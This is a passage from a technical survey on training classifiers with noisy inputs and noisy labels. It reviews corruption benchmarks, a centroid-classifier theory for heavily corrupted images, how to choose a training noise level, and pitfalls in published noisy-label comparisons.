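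The rate of input noise is usually the share of feature values that are wrong, not the share of examples with errors. A study that compares input noise with label noise at the same nominal rate therefore tends to corrupt more examples with input noise.

### Networks trained and tested on the same noise

Training a network on the same kind and strength of noise it will be tested on greatly improves its accuracy, but doesn't restore its clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 images with newly sampled Gaussian noise and tested it on images with noise of the same strength.

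| Standard deviation of the noise | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00625 | 100% | 96.0% |
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

Some of the decline is unavoidable, since noise destroys information about the image. But at a standard deviation of 0.15, the network was almost perfect on noisy versions of its training images and wrong on more than a fifth of the noisy test images. Training with fresh noise kept the network from memorizing particular noise patterns, but it still memorized the images underneath. The gap was smaller on ImageNet, which has far more images. At a standard deviation of 0.8, accuracy in noise was 65.2% on training images and 54.0% on test images.

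Earlier work had found that the benefits of this kind of training can be very narrow. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday classes and trained a separate 50-layer network on each kind of distortion, such as blur, low contrast or noise. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on. Two of the distortions were uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. On each of these, every network not trained on that noise scored close to chance (6.25%), including the network trained on the other one, although the two look much alike to people.

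Training on many distortions at once didn't make networks accurate on noise they hadn't been trained on. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight distortions each, omitting uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both did well on the distortions used in training, but their accuracy on the omitted noise was only 11% to 14%. A network trained on that noise alone scored above 70%.

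### Milder noise and corruption benchmarks

Researchers usually measure generalization to noisy inputs on a corruption benchmark, which applies a fixed set of distortions to the test images of a known dataset. ImageNet-C, the best known, has 15 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C and MNIST-C are similar benchmarks with smaller images. Training a network on ordinary images and testing it on one of these benchmarks follows the clean-train/noisy-test protocol.

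Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got a much better result from noise training than Geirhos and colleagues had, in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. Training a ResNet-50 with Gaussian or speckle noise (random variation that scales with a pixel's brightness) was enough to match the best earlier results on ImageNet-C, even though most of the corruptions in that benchmark aren't noise.

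Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the far stronger noise in the 2018 experiments. Geirhos and colleagues replaced up to 95% of the pixels in their salt-and-pepper images, and they converted images to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. A network can probably classify such images only by learning features specific to that noise, whereas mild noise leaves most of the ordinary features usable.

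Rusak and colleagues also started from a pretrained network, kept half of every batch clean, and chose the noise level by testing several, whereas Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch. The two groups asked different questions, too. Their results are compatible because a score averaged over many corruptions and severities can rise substantially while accuracy on one severe, unfamiliar noise stays near chance.

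Rusak and colleagues then trained a small second network to generate the noise that confused the classifier most, and trained the classifier against it. This raised robustness further, and the result held up on corruptions other than noise. When the generator could also make neighbouring pixels vary together, the classifier improved on snow, which resembles this noise.

An average over corruptions can hide large losses. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with Gaussian noise of a strength drawn at random for each image, up to a maximum, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C:

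| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 76.3% | 59.3% | 92.2% |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| Noise up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 41.5% |

Training with noise up to 0.1 raised average accuracy by five points but lowered accuracy on low-contrast images by 33 points. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 19.4%. Fog caused similar losses. A likely reason is that lower contrast shrinks the differences between pixels, and the network has learned to ignore small differences as noise. Ford and colleagues did not test this explanation.

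Tiny changes to the noise can also matter. The public version of ImageNet-C is stored as JPEG files, and the compression alters the noise in ways that people can hardly see. At the most severe level of Gaussian noise, a network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise scored 57% when they applied the corruption directly to the images and 10% on the public files. Averaged over the five severities, its lead over an ordinary network fell from 27 points to about 4 on the public files. ImageNet-C scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version.

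### Learning from images that are mostly noise

Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, studied training with extreme input noise. They used three sets of small greyscale images, each with ten classes: MNIST's digits, Fashion-MNIST's clothing and KMNIST's handwritten Japanese characters. In their main noise model, each pixel independently has a probability p of being replaced by a random value between 0 and 1, so the image is clean at p = 0 and pure noise at p = 1. In a second model, each pixel becomes (1 − p) times its true value plus p times a random number.

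The networks had three hidden layers of 128 units. They were trained for 20 epochs on noisy images and tested on clean ones (noisy-train/clean-test). The noise was fixed, and each setting was repeated with 100 different noisy versions of the training set. At a corruption level of p = 0.75, when people can barely recognize the training images, accuracy was around 80% to 90% on MNIST and 70% to 80% on the other two sets. At p = 0.8, it was about 70% or more on all three. Accuracy stayed well above chance past 90% corruption and fell to 10% only as p approached 1.

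In another MNIST experiment, they corrupted the training and test images separately, at every combination of levels. The best training level was close to the test level, and training on clean images was best only for clean test images. This agrees with Quinlan's much older finding that a decision tree built from corrupted data can beat a correct tree on corrupted inputs. But whatever the training level, the networks always did best on clean test images.

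The paper's text describes the results on clean test images as identical in the two MNIST experiments. Its appendix shows that these results can't be exactly the same, because the second experiment drew new noise each time the network processed an image and used a slightly larger training set.

### Why heavy noise leaves only the class averages

A network can learn from such images because the noise averages out over many examples. Suppose a pixel averages 0.8 over the clean images of one class and 0.2 over those of another. At p = 0.9, the averages over the corrupted images are 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53 and 0.47. In a single image, this difference of 0.06 is much smaller than the noise, which has a standard deviation of about 0.3. But MNIST has over 5,000 training images per class, so each class average is off by only about 0.004, and the difference between the classes is roughly ten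 times its chance error.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues show that a wide network trained on heavily corrupted inputs does something very close to this. The argument goes as follows:

1. A very wide network trained with squared error predicts like a kernel method, from the new input's similarity to each training input.
2. If the training inputs are pure noise, no training image is special. The method weighs all of them alike, and apart from chance every class gets the same score.
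3. If a small share 1 − p of the signal survives, the similarity between a test image and each training image shifts by an amount proportional to 1 − p and to the overlap between the test image and the clean original.
4. Because the method still weighs all training images alike, a class's score adds up these shifts over its images. The sum is proportional to the overlap between the test image and the average clean image of the class.

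With n training images, K classes and d pixels, the score of class i for a clean test image x is approximately

constant + A·√(n/(Kd))·ξᵢ + B·(1 − p)·(n/K)·sᵢ(x),

where sᵢ(x) = (1/d)·Σₖ xₖ(x̄ᵢₖ − x̄ₖ). Here x̄ᵢₖ is the average of pixel k over the clean training images of class i, x̄ₖ is its average over all classes, and ξᵢ is a random number left over from the noise. The network picks the class with the highest score, so without the random term it would pick the class whose average the test image most resembles. Averages of this kind are called centroids. The match is a product of pixel values, not a distance, so it selects the nearest centroid exactly only when the centroids are equally long.

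The number of layers and the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit) affect only the constants A and B. The noise distribution matters only through its mean and variance. B is always positive if the inputs and the noise have the same scale. Otherwise B can be negative, and the network then favors the class that the image resembles least.

The formula also predicts how much data compensates for noise. The squared ratio of the signal to the random term grows in proportion to

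(1 − p)² · d · n/K.

Raising corruption from 90% to 95% halves the surviving signal, so keeping the same ratio requires four times as many images per class. This scaling holds only for moderate n, because other terms become important when the training set is very large.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested the theory on networks with 2,048 units per layer, trained on 4,000 images with squared error. After they fitted three constants for each dataset, the formula matched the networks' average outputs almost exactly at 97% corruption, and their accuracy between 90% and 100% corruption. Below about 90%, the networks began to deviate from the formula. The measured signal-to-noise ratio rose with n·d at a slope of 1.03 on logarithmic axes, compared with a predicted slope of 1.

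Their first experiment offers weaker support. At about p = 0.9, the smaller networks were as accurate as a centroid classifier built from clean images. But the centroid classifier's accuracy doesn't depend on p, so any network that starts above it on clean data and ends at chance must match it at some p.

### How far the result reaches

A centroid rule's accuracy depends on how well the class averages separate the classes. In MNIST and its two relatives, every object is centred and about the same size, so the average "3" still looks like a 3. Photographs of dogs show them in any position against any background, so their average is close to a grey blur. Tahmassebpur and colleagues say that, for this reason, their result doesn't make networks robust on every dataset.

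In tests by Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, a linear classifier on CIFAR-10's raw pixels reached only 41% accuracy, even with clean labels. The centroid rule is also linear, so a network that noise has reduced to this rule would probably do no better. The experiments used only fully connected networks, though Tahmassebpur and colleagues expect similar reasoning to apply to other designs that behave like kernel methods when they are very wide.

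The noise also has to be independent for a larger dataset to average it out. Random pixel replacements cancel in the average because they are drawn separately for each pixel of each image. An instrument that always reads two degrees high shifts every average by two degrees, however large the dataset. If one clinic sees most of the ill patients and its instrument drifts, the error predicts the label, and the classifier will learn to use it.

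### Choosing the training noise level

If the noise at test time is known, the training noise should match it in kind and strength. The practitioner can first measure the noise, for example by having the instrument read the same object many times. Training data from the same instrument already match and need no added noise. If the training data are cleaner, the practitioner can add noise to make up the difference. The variances of independent Gaussian errors add. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 units in the training readings and 5 in the field readings, the added noise should have a standard deviation of 4, since 3² + 4² = 5².

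If the training data are noisier than the inputs the classifier will face, adding noise can't correct the mismatch, and repeated measurements or a cleaner subset are a better remedy. Mannino, Yang and Ryu (2007), in *Classification Algorithm Sensitivity to Training Data with Non Representative Attribute Noise*, conclude that for classical classifiers it is more important to avoid training noise above the level in the field than below it.

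If the level is uncertain, the choice depends on how likely each level is. Suppose an experimenter trains three versions of a classifier and tests each at three noise levels, with these results:

| Training noise | Accuracy, clean inputs | Accuracy, moderate noise | Accuracy, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 80% | 40% |
| Moderate | 96% | 92% | 65% |
| Heavy | 90% | 88% | 80% |

If 70% of future inputs will be clean, 25% moderately noisy and 5% very noisy, the expected accuracies are 90.6%, 93.5% and 89.0%, so moderate training noise is best. If all three levels are equally likely, they are 72.7%, 84.3% and 86.0%, so heavy training noise is best. The validation inputs for such a comparison need correct labels and noise drawn separately from the training noise.

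When the test noise level is completely unknown, Tahmassebpur and colleagues suggest training at the level with the best average accuracy over all test levels from 0 to 100%. On MNIST that was about 65% corruption. The average test level was 50%, so on these images it was better to train with too much noise than too little, contrary to the advice of Mannino and colleagues. The 65% figure shouldn't be applied to other data, because it comes from images that stay recognizable under extreme noise and gives near-total corruption as much weight as none, a weighting that would suit few real instruments.

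If the kind of noise is also unknown, the image experiments favour the method Rusak and colleagues used, with mild noise, a strength chosen by testing, and half of each batch left clean. The test should include corruptions not used in training and score each one separately, because a network can become more accurate on noisy images while losing most of its accuracy on foggy ones.

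## Judging a published comparison

Published comparisons of noise-tolerant methods often disagree. Co-teaching, for example, raised accuracy in one test on human-labelled CIFAR-10 images and lowered it in another. The dataset, the epoch at which researchers measure accuracy and how thoroughly they tune the baseline can each affect the result more than the choice of method.

### What each dataset can show

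CIFAR with injected noise gives the most control. The experimenter chooses the transition matrix, knows which labels are wrong, and can change the noise rate without changing anything else. The test labels are the original ones, which Northcutt and colleagues found to be mostly correct.

Wei and colleagues collected human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to make CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. These versions keep the original images and test sets, so researchers can compare human errors directly with injected ones. The "worst" CIFAR-10N labels have a 40% noise rate, about twice that of a single worker. Some "wrong" labels in CIFAR-100N are defensible. For photographs of a man holding a flatfish, the official label is usually "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

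Clothing1M has one million training images and WebVision has 2.4 million, and both contain real label errors from the web. Researchers test on smaller sets that people have checked. Most of the training images have no verified label, so nobody can count how many errors a network has memorized. Wei and colleagues add that with large images, differences in computing power, image augmentation and extra clean data can make comparisons unfair.

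*Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) provides a benchmark with real label errors from the web. Annotators marked each training image as correctly or wrongly labelled, so experimenters can set the share of errors anywhere from 0% to 80%. Wei and colleagues object that controlling the share this way may disturb the natural pattern of errors.

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, create label errors by degrading the inputs, for example with blur, fog or missing values. Four or five different classifiers predict the class of each degraded input, and one of their predictions, chosen at random, becomes the recorded label. The benchmark, CILN, has 90 settings built from CIFAR-10, MNIST and a table of census records.

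Noisy Ostracods is a dataset of 71,466 photographed specimens of tiny crustaceans, which specialists classified over about ten years. In *Noisy Ostracods*, Hu, Hong and colleagues (2024) describe errors that injected noise rarely imitates. A misspelled genus name became its own class, and about three quarters of the images in one catch-all class belonged to other genera. Some shells were broken or badly photographed. The largest class has over 22,000 times as many images as the smallest.

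| Dataset | Source of wrong training labels | Noise rate | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, injected noise | Random draws | Chosen | Original, mostly clean |
| CIFAR-10N, CIFAR-100N | Crowd workers | 9–40%, 40% | Original, mostly clean |
| Clothing1M | Web | About 38% | Checked by people |
| WebVision | Web search | Unknown | Checked by people |
| Controlled web noise | Web | 0–80%, chosen | Original |
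| CILN | Classifiers shown degraded inputs | 6–75% | Original |
| Noisy Ostracods | Specialists, records and photography | About 5.6% | Checked, genus only |

Original test labels are not always clean enough for a fair comparison. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Learning for Text Classification*, found that 0.61% to 15.77% of the labels were wrong in text datasets that earlier studies had treated as error-free. If 15.77% of the test labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would score only 84.2%. Liu and colleagues built a corrected version of one Chinese dataset to compare methods more accurately.

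### Why results on injected noise may not carry over

Wei and colleagues injected noise into CIFAR with the same transition matrix as the human labels, so that only the choice of mislabelled images differed. On the "worst" CIFAR-10N labels, the results were:

| Method | Injected noise | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| Co-teaching+, a later version of co-teaching | 85.9% | 83.3% |
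| DivideMix | 92.9% | 92.6% |

DivideMix led plain training by six points with injected noise and by 15 with human labels. Wei and colleagues explain that people mislabel ambiguous images, and a network memorizes those wrong labels more easily. On CIFAR-100, plain training lost only about one point when human labels replaced injected noise.

The specialised methods looked worse on the real noise in Noisy Ostracods. Starting from ImageNet weights, a ResNet-50 trained with plain cross-entropy reached 96.0% accuracy, and ten other methods scored between 94.8% and 96.8%. Hu and colleagues note that the plain network's 4.0% error is below the 5.6% noise rate, and suggest that pretrained networks can therefore learn well from noisy labels. That comparison is misleading because the noise rate counts unusable images as well as wrong labels. Of the 795 faulty examples they found in the test and validation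 sets, they deleted 475 with unusable images and corrected the labels of the other 320, which made up 2.3% of the remaining examples. With so few wrong labels and a pretrained network, the noise also did little harm for any method to correct.

The location of the label errors matters as well as their number. Suppose the classes don't overlap and 20% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, the noise is class-preserving, and the best classifier for the noisy labels predicts the true class for every input. But if all the errors fall in 30% of the inputs, where two thirds of the labels are switched to one other class, the best classifier for the noisy labels is wrong on all of those inputs, and its clean accuracy is 70%.

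Oyen and colleagues tested several kinds of label noise on artificial data. The most harmful kind mislabelled points far from the class boundaries, where the true class is most obvious, and gave them the most plausible wrong label. It lowered accuracy markedly at noise rates of only 10% and 20%. When every point was equally likely to be mislabelled and only the choice of wrong label depended on the features, the result was indistinguishable from that of class-dependent noise, so the damage came from mislabelling some points more often than others.

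The worst case is probably unusual, since people tend to err on ambiguous examples near the boundaries. The effect was also less consistent on images. At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, making the errors depend on the image changed the accuracy of four noise-tolerant methods by at most two points. At 40%, the changes ranged from a loss of eight points to a gain of 17.

CILN shows how much the pattern can matter at a high noise rate. Islam and colleagues compared it with PL-IDN, an older benchmark whose labels come from imperfect classifiers looking at clean images. In all three rows below, the networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, and only the labels differed:

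| Source of labels | Noise rate | Plain training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| CILN, grainy images | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| CILN, low-contrast images | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |

Islam and colleagues argue that a wrong label can suit the degraded image, so the network fits it easily, with low loss. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the networks never saw the degraded images. The concentration of errors probably matters more. With grainy images, "frog" made up about 32% of all labels, and only 24% of those were right. Methods that treat low loss as a sign of a correct label would keep many of these wrong labels.

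The DivideMix figures should be read with some caution. It scored 69.2% on PL-IDN at 10.8% noise, compared with 84.4% for plain training. Wei and colleagues got 95.0% from it on the CIFAR-10N majority labels, which have 9% noise. CILN uses fewer training images, but that alone is unlikely to put DivideMix 15 points behind plain training, so the settings or the implementation may be the cause.

### LNMBench and its three scores

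Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, introduced LNMBench, which compares ten methods and plain cross-entropy on seven medical datasets. Four datasets have injected noise, either symmetric or instance-dependent, at rates of 20%, 50% and 90%. The other three have real label errors. Ma and colleagues ran every experiment three times and report three scores:

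- The best score is the highest test accuracy of any epoch. It requires the test labels, so no practitioner could obtain it.
- The last score is the average test accuracy over the final epochs, which is what a practitioner gets without early stopping.
- The noisy-validation score is the test accuracy at the epoch with the highest accuracy on noisy validation data.

The table gives the three scores on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, and on DRTiD, a set of retinal photographs. Community health workers labelled DRTiD's training images, and experts agreed on the correct labels.

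| Method | PathMNIST, 50% instance-dependent: best / noisy validation / last | DRTiD, real noise: best / noisy validation / last |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 76.6 / 76.3 / 56.5 | 61.5 / 59.4 / 46.4 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 90.4 / 90.4 / 56.2 | 58.9 / 55.1 / 56.0 |
| Co-teaching | 91.9 / 89.6 / 86.5 | 48.2 / 36.9 / 38.3 |
| DivideMix | 92.3 / 88.4 / 82.4 | 53.6 / 52.7 / 41.1 |

On PathMNIST, symmetric cross-entropy is no better than plain training on the last score, but it is 14 points better on the best and noisy-validation scores. On DRTiD, plain cross-entropy has the highest best score and the highest noisy-validation score of all eleven methods, but it trails symmetric cross-entropy by almost ten points at the end of training. With 50% symmetric noise on PathMNIST, co-teaching scores 30 points higher than plain training on the last score and five points lower on the noisy-validation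 score.

LNMBench's overall ranking uses the last score, which favours methods that resist late memorization. Co-teaching and DISC, a method that selects and relabels examples, came first overall. The order changed with the noise: selection methods led under instance-dependent noise, while symmetric cross-entropy and another regularization method led on the real datasets. The noisy-validation scores are more relevant to someone who stops training early.

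For plain cross-entropy, stopping training based on noisy validation data lowered the score only slightly, consistent with Toner and Storkey's findings. At injected noise rates up to 50%, the noisy-validation score was never more than about three points below the best score. The gap was nine points on CheXpert's chest X-rays and 11 points for co-teaching on DRTiD. Some of the printed table entries can't be right. On BloodMNIST with 50% noise, DivideMix has a best score of 85.0% and a noisy-validation score of 90.5%, even though the best score should be the highest of any epoch.

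Ma and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail under severe noise, but no method could have done well in some of those tests. PathMNIST has nine classes, so under symmetric noise the correct label stops being the most likely one when 88.9% of the labels are wrong. If 90% are wrong, the correct label has a probability of 10% and each wrong one 11.25%. The paper describes redrawing 90% of the labels from all nine classes, which would leave 20% of them correct, but nearly all the scores are below 25%, which fits a test with 90% wrong labels better.

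The instance-dependent noise can leak information about the test images into the training labels. To create this noise, Ma and colleagues train a classifier on clean data, use it to find plausible wrong labels for each training image, and draw the noisy label from those. Their algorithm specifies the clean test set as this classifier's training data.

Suppose a test image of tissue B looks like tissue A. The noise-generating classifier learns to label such images B, so it is more likely to mislabel similar training images of A as B. A network that memorizes those wrong labels will then tend to label the test image B, which is correct. The leak could therefore make memorization look less harmful than it is. The effect may be small, and the algorithm may be misdescribed, since elsewhere the paper calls the clean data a "reference set". Training the classifier on a separate part of the training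 set would remove the doubt. This problem does not affect the results with symmetric noise and real errors.

### What accuracy leaves out

In Noisy Ostracods, DivideMix had an accuracy of 95.5%, against 96.0% for plain cross-entropy. But its F1 score, which Hu and colleagues evidently average over the classes, was 54.9% against 79.5%. DivideMix did well on the common genera and badly on many rare ones. The most accurate method, at 96.8%, also had a lower F1 score than plain cross-entropy.

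Ma and colleagues traced a similar failure on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images in which one class dominates. At 20% noise, co-teaching discarded all the correctly labelled examples of two rare classes early in training and never recognized either class. As in Li and Wang's skin-lesion tests, the rare classes had high losses. On DRTiD, co-teaching also misclassified every image in the last two of the five classes.

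A classifier in use may also receive inputs that belong to none of its classes, and should then withhold an answer. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven noise-tolerant methods detect such inputs, a task called out-of-distribution detection. They measured the AUROC of the energy score, −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is high when all the class scores zₖ are low and so should be higher for unfamiliar images.

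With 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, six of the methods had accuracies between 74.6% and 79.3%, but their AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images varied much more. It ranged from 47.8% to 77.4% on images from the similar CIFAR-10 dataset, and from 56.6% to 76.1% on very different images, such as house numbers and textures. Mao and colleagues attribute the poor scores to familiar images that the network misclassifies with low confidence, which the detector cannot distinguish from unfamiliar ones. When they trained DivideMix on noisy labels instead of clean ones, the AUROC for separating its misclassified images from unfamiliar ones fell from about 71% to 50%, which is chance. Still, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of about 0.71 overall, and on the web-labelled Food-101N the most accurate method was also the best detector.

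### Clean labels used for tuning

Researchers may choose a method's settings using clean labels that a practitioner would not have. According to *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025), earlier meta-learning methods use 1,000 extra clean validation images on CIFAR-10 by default. Herde, Lührs and Huseljic (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, report that researchers typically evaluate methods for learning from crowdsourced labels either with default settings, which perform poorly, or with settings tuned on correct labels, which is often unrealistic.

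How well noisy validation data can replace clean data depends on the task. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* found noisy validation data about as useful for correcting labels as 1,500 to 3,000 clean images, and Herde and colleagues also got good results from tuning on crowd labels alone. But *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) found that filters tuned on noisy validation data did no better than not filtering. Tuning often resulted in removing nothing, because errors that follow the same pattern in the training and validation sets look like correct labels. With clean validation data, filtering helped most of the time. A filter's published advantage may therefore depend on the clean labels used to set its threshold.

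### A checklist, applied to one paper

1. Did the researchers use clean labels to train, tune or stop the method? If so, the baseline should have had the same labels.
2. Did the method receive the true noise rate, as co-teaching usually does?
3. Which epoch do the scores come from? The best test epoch gives an upper limit.
4. Did plain cross-entropy get the same pretraining, early stopping and number of tuning runs?
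5. How many random seeds did the researchers use, and do they report the average or the best run? Hu and colleagues put the most accurate of five runs in their main table.
6. Does the paper give the recall of each class (the share of its examples that the classifier gets right)?

The paper by Mao and colleagues makes a plausible claim, but its evidence is uneven. The preprint omits the methods' settings, so a reader can't check the first two points. Mao and colleagues chose which version of each network to test without using unfamiliar images, but they don't say whether they used clean test accuracy. The main table has no row for plain cross-entropy, so it can't show whether noise-tolerant methods detect unfamiliar images worse than ordinary training does. They acknowledge that each entry comes from a single run. Per-class recall is missing too, though it matters less on CIFAR, where the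 classes are the same size.

Comparing the numbers with each other reveals further problems. On two sets of CIFAR-10N labels, five of six methods have exactly the same AUROC, although their accuracies differ, which suggests a copying error or reused results. The spread on similar images also depends on one method, RRL, which scores below 50% in several settings and may not suit the energy score. Without it, the five other methods of comparable accuracy lie between 75.7% and 77.4%, close enough that a change of seed could reorder them. On very different images, the same five range from 60.4% to 76.1%, which is better evidence that methods with comparable accuracy can differ in detection.
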